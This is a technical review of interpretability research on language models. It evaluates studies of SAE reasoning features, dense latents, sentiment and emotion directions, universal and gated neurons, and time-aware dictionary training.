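|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes the results as minimal changes or degradations, which is too mild for a fall in accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Two of the steered models scored lower than that, probably because they often failed to produce a usable answer. Steering this strongly along any direction might damage a model, so the experiment gives little evidence about what the three features represent.

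Galichin and colleagues had more success with the DeepSeek model at the same steering strength. Their best feature raised the AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to 66.7%, four more problems out of 30, and the GPQA score from 50% to 53%. But they had first tried all 46 features on another benchmark, MATH-500, and kept the nine that did best plus one that shortened the answers. Picking the best of ten features on a 30-problem test tends to exaggerate its effect. The best feature also slightly shortened the chains of thought on all three benchmarks, so longer deliberation can't explain its gain.

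Even improved answers wouldn't settle the dispute, because a feature that merely makes the word "wait" more likely could improve them too. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that raised accuracy on competition problems by replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with "wait". *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* reports a gain of 7 percentage points from redirecting a model's reasoning strategy, but this result is ambiguous in the same way. Its features are useful for control, whether or not they represent the strategy itself.

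### The case for reasoning features

Galichin and colleagues don't respond in their paper to Ma and colleagues, whose preprint appeared in January 2026. Their best evidence against a purely lexical explanation comes from a different experiment, in which they trained an SAE on the base Llama model with general text, then continued training with reasoning text, the reasoning model or both. They counted each of the 46 features as present if the new SAE had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original feature's.

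| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | General | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning | General | 0% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

If these features only detected words such as "wait", we might expect an SAE trained on the base model to find them too, since the base model processed the same reasoning text. The result suggests that training the model to reason changed its activations around these words. However, the base model could have a feature for "wait" that points in another direction, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their cosine test would miss such a match. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the directions are specific to the reasoning model, but it doesn't show that they represent reasoning rather than a new use of familiar words.

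Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE but chose their own candidate features by Cohen's $d$. Injecting tokens had a large effect on 46 of the 100 candidates from mathematics and 25 of the 100 from general questions. The candidates might not include the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected by their activity around particular words in much longer texts. Running the injection and paraphrase tests on those 46 features would most directly address the disagreement.

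The study by Ma and colleagues doesn't rule out reasoning inside the model. They note that their search for counterexamples isn't exhaustive and depends on Gemini's abilities, and that their results apply only to the models and SAEs they tested. Reasoning may also involve many features, layers and tokens together, in which case no single feature would pass their test. Absorption could leave gaps in a general reasoning feature. A different kind of dictionary might do better. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), an SAE trained on chunks of text detected 66% of backtracking passages that had no cue words, compared with under 5% for SAEs trained on single tokens.

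## SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens

Some SAE features are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens, whereas GPT-2's feature for "sovereign" is active on only 0.008%. It is often hard to tell what these dense features respond to. Researchers often assumed they were noise, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

Sun and colleagues argue instead that dense features represent signals the model itself keeps at most positions, such as the position within a sentence. They mainly studied the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer. Their evidence is good for some kinds of dense feature, but they explain fewer than half of the dense features, so the title *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* is too general.

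### Why a sparsity penalty allows dense features

SAEs can learn dense features despite a sparsity penalty, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. Their usual penalty for JumpReLU SAEs counts the active features at each token, so its average is proportional to $\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the firing rate of feature $i$. One feature that is active on 40% of tokens therefore adds as much to the average penalty as 400 features that are each active on 0.1%. The SAE will keep the dense feature if it reduces the reconstruction error enough.

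To discourage dense features, Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate, which makes the penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

If $p_0$ is 10%, the feature with a 40% firing rate now adds 2.0 to the penalty, while the 400 rare features together add about 0.4. In SAEs with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, this penalty largely eliminated dense features and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

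It also tended to improve the average interpretability score weighted by each feature's firing rate. Without this weighting, an SAE could score well with thousands of interpretable word-pair features even if a few uninterpretable dense features did most of the reconstruction.

These results show that an SAE can work without dense features, but they don't show that dense features are mistakes. Smith and colleagues point out that the new penalty may simply split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret.

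### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are only a by-product of training. They took activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense features were only a by-product, the new SAE should still develop them. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features.

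The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense features, while the control still learned many. This happened both for SAEs with 16,384 features and for SAEs with 32,768.

This is good evidence that dense features come from particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model has a dense signal along each of them. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy combinations of sparse signals, and removing the directions of those features would eliminate them too. The last layer also has unusual dense features, so the test would be worth repeating in a middle layer.

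An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs with different random starting points learned different dense features, but that these features lay in much the same subspace. This makes sense if sparsity does little to determine the directions. Suppose a model has two signals, $a$ and $b$. An SAE could use one feature for each, or one for $a+b$ and one for $a-b$. If only one signal is usually present, the second option activates two features and the first activates only one. If both are nearly always present, the two options activate a similar number of features. A dense feature's activations across tokens may therefore mix signals that the model keeps separate.

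### Opposite pairs

Dense features often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each feature's encoder row $e_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$ with those of every other feature:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If the two cosines are −0.95 and −0.98, for example, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense features also had high scores in GPT-2 Small and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

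The workshop paper adds that the two features in a pair are never active at the same token. We would expect this if they represent one signal that can be positive or negative, because an SAE feature can't have a negative score. If the signal is 3, −2, 1 and −4 at four tokens, one feature can score 3, 0, 1 and 0 and its partner 0, 2, 0 and 4. An ICA component could represent the same signal by itself.

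However, a signal doesn't need to have two signs to be split this way. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty that has to represent a single varying quantity. The SAE adds a constant, its bias, to every reconstruction, so the features only need to supply each value's distance from the bias. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the sum of the scores is lowest if the bias is the median. Here are two invented signals:

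| Values at five tokens | Bias | Sum of scores | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2 (median) | 12 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 3, 10 | 0 (median) | 13 | 1 |

The first signal is never negative, but the SAE does better with two opposite features, one for values above 2 and one for values below. The second signal is at its minimum on most tokens, so its median is also its minimum and one feature is enough. In general, a signal gets two features if it is above its minimum on more than half of tokens. At most half of the values can be on each side of the median, so neither feature can be active on more than 50% of tokens. Dorrell notes that this matches the upper limit in the Gemma results.

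An opposite pair is therefore weak evidence for two opposite concepts, because it could just separate high and low values of one quantity, such as the length of the sentence so far.

Work on SAEs that allow negative scores suggests the same. *AbsTopK* (2025) recommends them because ordinary SAEs split concepts with two ends, such as male and female, into separate features. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained such SAEs on two other models in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, but a blinded audit rarely found a nameable opposition between a feature's positive and negative sides. The audit didn't specifically examine dense features, though.

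Some features in real SAEs exceed the 50% limit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that typically 0.02% to 0.04% of an SAE's features are active on more than 90% of inputs, which would be three to seven features out of 16,384. In one JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, the share was 10.18%. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) also lists features that are active on over 90% of tokens. These results are consistent with Dorrell's proof, which covers only an ideal SAE and a single dimension.

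### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features with a separate test for each kind:

| Kind | Measure | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | Share of changed completions that moved in the intended direction after steering | 75% |
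| Nullspace | Share of the encoder row in the ten directions with the least direct effect on predictions | 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | 90% |
| Meaningful words | How well the type of word predicts whether the feature is active (AUC) | 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine with the first principal component | 0.75 |

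**Position.** Sun and colleagues projected the activations from 5,000 texts onto each feature's decoder vector, without a threshold. One feature in layer 5 responds to the starts of sentences and another to the starts of paragraphs. The paragraph feature did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks and not just newline tokens. This information would be useful at every token, since the length of a sentence so far helps predict when it will end.

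In a smaller analysis of GPT-2 Small, one researcher found another kind of position signal by averaging SAE activations at each position in the text. In most layers, the average rose and fell about twice over the model's 1,024 positions, and in layers 1 to 3 about four times. GPT-2's learned position vectors follow a helix with roughly two turns. These vectors are probably the source of the pattern, since it disappeared when the researcher set them to zero or shuffled them, although both changes also made the model's predictions worse.

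This is weak evidence about dense features, because an average over many features doesn't identify any particular one, and Gemma 2 has no learned position vectors. But the result suggests that the correlation test could miss some features related to position. If a feature's score followed a smooth wave with two full cycles, its rank correlation with the distance from the start of the text would be at most 0.375, just below the cut-off.

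Some dense features in the middle layers stay active over long runs of tokens, but what they seem to represent changes from text to text. In one text, a feature in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two features were active on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair tracks which of a text's main ideas is current and has no fixed meaning.

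To test this, they steered the model towards one feature or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the passages in that text where the first feature had been active or those where the second had. For several pairs, more than 75% of the judgements that changed moved in the intended direction. Judgements were unclear much more often when the example passages came from other texts. For the highest-scoring pairs, 53% to 80% were unclear, compared with 2% to 5% for passages from the same text.

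The steering results show that these directions affect what the model writes about. The rise in unclear judgements is less informative, because a continuation about casinos will resemble other passages about casinos more than passages on other topics. The directions could still have a fixed but abstract meaning, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a contrast between background information and current events would fit both texts.

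**Entropy.** About 0.4% of the features in layer 25 point partly towards directions that barely affect any token's logit directly. Three-quarters of these nullspace features are dense, and it is hard to tell what they do from their top tokens. Some seem to control the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

They can do this because the model rescales its final activation to a standard size before making a prediction. If the activation grows along a direction with no direct effect on the logits, rescaling shrinks the rest of the activation, and the logits shrink with it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 4 and 0. The first has a probability of 98%, and halving both logits lowers it to 88%.

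Sun and colleagues found that ablating one opposite pair of nullspace features lowered the entropy, and that the effect was much smaller when they kept the rescaling factor fixed. This is the best evidence for any of the six kinds, because it connects the features to a specific step in the model's computation. But other nullspace features had almost no effect on entropy, so this explanation doesn't apply to the whole group.

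**First letters.** Layer 25 also has 114 features that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter, and 21 of them are dense. These features affect predictions of the next token, whereas the first-letter features that Chanin and colleagues studied detect the first letter of the current word. The feature for R, for example, is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. A feature for words that start with "br" is active on only 0.6%. These figures come from the decoder vectors, so they show which tokens a feature can affect directly, but not how much the model relies on it.

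**Parts of speech.** In the early layers, some dense features are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For many of them, this category predicts activity with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A feature would have an AUC of 0.8 if, for example, the category included 80% of the tokens where the feature is active and 20% of those where it is inactive. Sun and colleagues chose the category after narrower ones, such as verbs alone, predicted activity less well, so it may not be exactly what the features track.

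Rebuilding the top principal components explains only some dense features. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reports that dense features align with these components. Sun and colleagues found that one opposite pair rebuilds most of the first component, but the other dense features don't lie mainly in that component, or even in the top five. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity neither removed the features aligned with the first component nor added many more. These features are also hard to interpret, so the direction with the most variance doesn't necessarily represent a recognizable concept.

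### How dense features change with depth

Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces that dense features span in different layers. Layers 0 to 4 have similar subspaces, layers 10 to 22 share a different one, and the last few layers differ from both. The share of dense features is stable through most of the model and rises in the last two layers.

Features for parts of speech, sentences and paragraphs are most common in early layers, context-binding features in middle layers, and alphabet and nullspace features near the output. Features that track the distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model.

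A feature that fires often therefore doesn't necessarily represent a broad concept. The feature for R represents a single letter, and a feature for the start of a sentence can be active in texts on any subject without representing that subject.

Anthropic researchers found similar low-level patterns with a cross-layer transcoder, which has sparse features like an SAE but uses them to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs. They could plausibly interpret six of the ten densest features, including ones for content words, newlines and commas. They found no opposite pairs, so dense features don't have to come in such pairs. Even the two features for tokens that could end a sentence or clause and tokens that were unlikely to had a cosine of only −0.14.

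The transcoder had 30 million features, enough to divide these patterns much more finely, so Anthropic's researchers suspect that the other four dense features also have an interpretable role. Their function may be hard to see from the tokens, as it is for the entropy pair, but they could also be mixtures of several signals.

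## A sentiment direction and single neurons, token by token

SAEs and ICA produce directions first, and researchers then try to work out what each one means. They can also start with a concept and look for its direction, as Chanin and colleagues did with first letters. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They found that models represent sentiment at positive and negative words, and also at commas, full stops and names that express no sentiment themselves.

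### A direction from a few dozen adjectives

Tigges and colleagues generated short film reviews from a template. Each review contained an adjective and a verb that were either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". They collected the activations $a_x$ at the adjectives and looked for a direction that separated the positive reviews $P$ from the negative ones $N$. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from the other:

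$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x$$

Two other methods, PCA and the clustering algorithm k-means, don't use the labels, but they were very likely to find sentiment because the texts differ in little else. The remaining two were a linear probe and distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until swapping the scores of a positive and a negative text changes the model's prediction as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, so they are roughly the same.

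Tigges and colleagues scored tokens from ordinary web text along the sentiment direction and asked GPT-4 whether each was positive, negative or neutral in its context. Negative words dominated one end of the scale, positive words the other, and neutral words the wide middle. Although the direction was computed from a small set of adjectives, it classified 78% to 89% of tokens correctly among the 0.1% at each extreme, depending on the method.

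These scores come from the first layer, where an activation still mostly reflects the token itself. In later layers, the score also reflects negation. Between layers 1 and 10, the score at the negated word in phrases such as "You never fail" moved to the opposite side of the average in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on the method. "Fail" starts out negative and ends up positive, so a list of positive and negative words could not predict its score in layer 10.

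The direction also affects what the model predicts. On phrases from real film reviews, swapping the DAS score between a positive and a negative phrase reversed Pythia 1.4B's prediction in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The k-means direction reversed it in only 14.8%, so two directions with high cosine similarity can have very different effects.

### Sentiment at commas and names

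The evidence for storage at punctuation comes mainly from Pythia 2.8B. In one test, the model read a story in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model had to predict whether one of them, say John, feels excited or nervous. Some attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words before it. They then added information at the second mention of "John" and at "feels", and later heads used that information to make the prediction.

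Tigges and colleagues measured the comma's contribution by replacing the attention heads' value vectors at selected positions with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the heads couldn't shift their attention to other positions. Replacing the whole phrase, including the comma, reduced the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous" by 75%. Replacing only the words reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the comma by 37%.

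Punctuation mattered more as the distance between the preference and the rest of the story grew. When the story continued immediately after the full stop ending the preference, replacing the full stop had 29% of the effect of replacing the phrase. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, replacing it had 115% of the effect.

Template stories might encourage this behaviour, so Tigges and colleagues also used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They kept sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, which makes the starting accuracy 100%. They then ablated the sentiment direction in every layer:

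| Ablation | Fall in accuracy | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 38 points | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18 points | 18% |
| Whole activation at commas, replaced by the average comma | 19 points | 17% |
| Random directions, all tokens | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so a fall of 38 points removes 76% of the accuracy above chance, and a fall of 18 points removes 36%. The paper's abstract gives these two percentages and attributes nearly half of the total effect to commas. That is true for accuracy (18 out of 38), but commas account for only a quarter of the effect on the logit difference (18 out of 71). I put more weight on the logit difference because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. The effect of the commas is still large, given that nobody had arranged for them to follow the emotional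 words. Replacing the entire comma activation did about as much damage as removing the one direction, which suggests that sentiment is most of what the model uses from commas in this task.

A direction can be active at tokens where the model keeps a concept for later use as well as at tokens that express the concept, but only the tokens that express it look related to it. Suppose a sentiment direction scores −3 at the comma after "John hates parties" and +3 at the comma after "John loves parties" (the scores are invented). Its average score at commas is zero, and "hates" and "loves" will fill any list of its strongest tokens. An analyst who counts activation by vocabulary item would conclude that the comma is irrelevant to sentiment, or would dismiss its scores as noise. Comparing the same comma after opposite clauses shows that its score depends on the sentiment of the clause before it.

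It is less clear that sentiment is a single concept with two ends. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. If $x$ is that direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, then $x + y$ stands for positive sentiment and $x - y$ for negative sentiment. One could also start with separate positive and negative directions and derive $x$ and $y$ from them. Both descriptions span the same plane, so the trace along $y$ can't show which one the model uses, if either.

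### Emotion vectors in a larger model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from one direction to 171, each for an emotion word such as "happy", "calm" or "desperate". The researchers studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far larger than GPT-2 or Pythia. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, each with a character who experiences that emotion. For each story, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards. An emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions. They then removed from the vectors the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

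Although the vectors came from averaging over whole stories, they generally scored highest on the parts that express an emotion or let a reader infer one. The training text therefore doesn't determine how long a direction stays active, even when every token in a passage carries the same label.

The span also depends on the layer. In one pair of prompts, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the scores for "happy" differed at "hard" and "good" but hardly afterwards. In late layers, the difference shrank but persisted through the description of the party, then became pronounced again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

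Late layers also combine words that carry no emotion on their own. When a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great, early layers show no systematic difference at the digit that distinguishes the two doses. In late layers, the vector for "terrified" scores higher for the dangerous dose. The higher score can't reflect fear expressed in the text, because the user expresses none in either version.

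The colon plays a similar role to the commas in the sentiment study. Sofroniew and colleagues took eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply, and compared scores at the end of the user's message, at the colon and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The reply scores correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. Part of this gap may have little to do with the individual prompts. The "loving" vector, for example, rose at the colon in all eight. If the correlation pools all the emotions, any vector that is generally high in the assistant's turns will raise it.

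In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar scores at the emotion word. In late layers, negation reduced the score to nearly zero, whereas in the sentiment study it reversed the sign. This makes sense because "not bad" suggests something good, while "not nervous" doesn't imply any other particular emotion.

An emotion vector can activate again at a later name or pronoun for the person who has that emotion. In 16 scenarios, two people have different emotions, and a later sentence refers to both again. At "her", for example, the vector for that woman's emotion scored low in early layers and higher in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A trace for "calm" could therefore have one peak at "calm" and another at "her" several words later.

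Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would track a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the emotion had no bearing on the current words. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters express, hide or don't mention their emotions. Its accuracy on new dialogues was 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little discernible emotion, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A supervised direction can therefore score far above chance on held-out examples without tracking the intended concept elsewhere.

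The failed search doesn't prove that no such direction exists, but the other results suggest that the model may not need one. Attention can retrieve an emotion from earlier tokens when it is needed for a later word. The trace of a concept may therefore have long gaps because of how the model works, unlike the gaps that absorption produces in SAE features.

### Neurons that recur in different models

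A neuron needs no labels and no training beyond that of the model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that develop again when the same model is trained from a different random starting point, on the theory that these are more likely to have one clear meaning. They compared five copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations had the highest correlation with it. They then subtracted the best correlation available after a random rotation of the other copy's neurons:

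$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $m$ runs over the four other copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a rotated one. If the best matches average 0.85 with real neurons and 0.25 with rotated ones, the excess is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

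Universal neurons are usually off and occasionally very active. Their inputs before the activation function have a high kurtosis, while those of other neurons are typically close to a bell curve. Among the examples that Gurnee and colleagues describe are four quite different patterns across tokens:

| The neuron is active on | Range of words | What determines its activity |
|---|---|---|
| One letter, and more weakly on tokens that start with it | Narrow | The current token |
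| Whatever follows a comma | Almost unlimited | The previous token |
| Tokens at certain distances from the start of the text | Unlimited | Position |
| Medical text, such as research abstracts | Wide | The kind of text |

The comma neuron is a good test of any measure of breadth because two tokens of text are enough to predict its activity almost perfectly, yet the words on which it is active have nothing in common. Its lexical concentration is therefore very low, and an analyst might call it uninterpretable. Shifting its trace back by one token would turn it into an ordinary single-token detector.

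Some neurons are better understood by their effect on the model's predictions than by the tokens they activate on. One universal neuron makes the model less likely to predict whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Gurnee and colleagues identified it from its output weights, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Other neurons change the entropy of the prediction, like the pair of dense SAE features described earlier.

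A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that such neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% remain universal from one stage to the next. Ablating them makes the model's predictions significantly worse. But selecting only universal neurons leaves out at least 95% of all neurons and reveals little about whether the excluded neurons have a clear meaning.

### The two signs of a neuron

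GPT-2's neurons have only one side that matters, because their activation function turns negative inputs into values close to zero. Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers. If $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two input vectors and $x$ is the activation it receives, the neuron's own activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

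and it adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed output vector. The first factor acts as a gate. It is large when $g \cdot x$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g \cdot x$ is very negative. Here are four invented cases:

| Gate input $g \cdot x$ | Second input $u \cdot x$ | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

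When the gate is open, the neuron can add a lot of $w$ or a lot of $-w$, and the two can mean different things, as with the two sides of an ICA component. An analyst who sorts texts by the highest positive activation would never see the texts in the second row.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the relevant vector is $-w$. An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

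A neuron that responds to password cracking and the Gospels seems to be a clear case of polysemanticity if one looks only at its inputs. But its output in both cases corresponds to the word "John", though the two Johns have only the name in common. The neuron resembles a single-token feature, except that it responds before the token appears, so a list of the tokens where it is active would look incoherent.

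Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because the test only counts concepts contributed at the same time, a neuron could pass it every time and still be active in many unrelated texts, or contribute one concept with its positive activations and an unrelated one with its negative activations. The result is good evidence that a neuron's contribution at a given token is readable, but it doesn't show that each neuron responds to one subject.

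### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

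Counting poles is reasonable for gated neurons, but it gives a more favorable result than counting whole neurons would. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have a different job at each. The percentage also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. The training history shows a connection, but if any plausible chain of associations counted as one job, it would be hard to show that a neuron had more than one.

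Some neurons also respond weakly to subjects related to their main one. A neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These neurons look like detectors for one person and one ship when the activation threshold is high, but like detectors for broader topics when it is low. Cammarata thinks that lowering the threshold mostly adds related subjects and seldom makes a neuron uninterpretable.

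Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The audit tool had assessed each activation using only the text before it. A neuron of this kind could, for example, be active at "little" in "they climbed into the little boat", and a list of the tokens where it activates would not show why.

Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. These results support interpreting neurons by their highest and lowest activations, although the top and bottom 3% still contain much more text than the few dozen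 examples an analyst usually reads.

The study also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because the description "ships" would pass it for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic. Predicting the activation at each token is much harder. When a language model did this for strong activations, its simulated values undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture which words activate a neuron as well as which texts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic.

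The 92.2% figure may not apply to other models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups at each token, so most of its neurons are already unused at that token before anyone removes the weak ones. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token for the same 2.9% limit. Gemma 3 models, which use all of their neurons at every token, needed 37.9% of them at the smallest size and 21.5% at the largest, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. An explanation of one prediction may therefore have to cover more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

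Neurons are already useful as rough detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, which suggests that they respond to more than particular words. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

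## Dictionaries trained on neighbouring tokens and whole passages

A common complaint about SAE features is that their labels describe whole texts, while the tokens where the features fire seem random. A feature labelled "contract law" might have top examples that all come from legal documents, but switch on and off within each document for no obvious reason.

The sparsity penalty could produce this pattern, because it applies at every token where a feature is active. The SAE may therefore activate a feature only where the reduction in reconstruction error outweighs the penalty, even if the model represents the subject throughout.

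If SAE training causes the gaps in feature activations, a different kind of training should close them. Researchers have tried separating out the part of an activation that can be predicted from earlier tokens, rewarding similar scores at neighbouring tokens, and averaging activations over whole passages. Their results suggest that SAE training causes much of the sharpness. The new features are smoother, which is the most obvious evidence for this but also the weakest.

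### The assumption that positions are independent

*Priors in Time* explains the problem with a Bayesian reading of the SAE's loss. The reconstruction error measures how well a set of scores explains the activations, and the sparsity penalty expresses how plausible those scores were beforehand. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the prior plausibility of the scores $z_1, \dots, z_T$ at $T$ tokens is

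$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \|z_t\|_1\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda \|z_t\|_1\big)$$

The product has a separate factor for each token, which amounts to assuming that the tokens are independent. If a feature for contract law has an activation of 2 at four of eight tokens, it adds $8\lambda$ to the penalty whether those four tokens are consecutive or alternate with inactive ones, although an unbroken run is far more plausible for a feature that represents a topic. The loss also treats every position alike, as if the 500th token of a text needed no more features than the first.

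Activations from two language models fit neither assumption. The number of dimensions along which they varied grew steadily with position in the text, and the correlation between activations a fixed distance apart depended on their position. An artificial signal with constant statistics showed neither effect. The activations at the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation.

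That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 500 vectors can span more than a fifth of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, and activations vary much more along some directions than others. Even 500 activations from an unrelated text would probably account for a good deal of the variance.

Assuming that a feature's activations are independent across tokens doesn't by itself produce gaps. Under that assumption, a run of consecutive active tokens is as likely as the same number of scattered ones, so the data determine which pattern appears. Luo and colleagues tested how much an ordinary SAE misses by ignoring earlier tokens. They let each feature's score at the previous token contribute to the current reconstruction along the same decoder vector, with a separately fitted weight for each feature. This removed less than 1% of the remaining error in both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. ICA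 also ignores token order, yet some of Liu and Han's ICA traces looked smooth.

A limit on the number of active features is a more direct cause. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature per token and must reconstruct the activations (5, 4) and (4, 5). It needs a separate feature for each, so one feature switches off and another switches on even though the activations are only 13 degrees apart. *Priors in Time* proves more generally that if the limit is too low for the number of ways in which nearby activations differ, an SAE with low error must use different sets of features for some of them.

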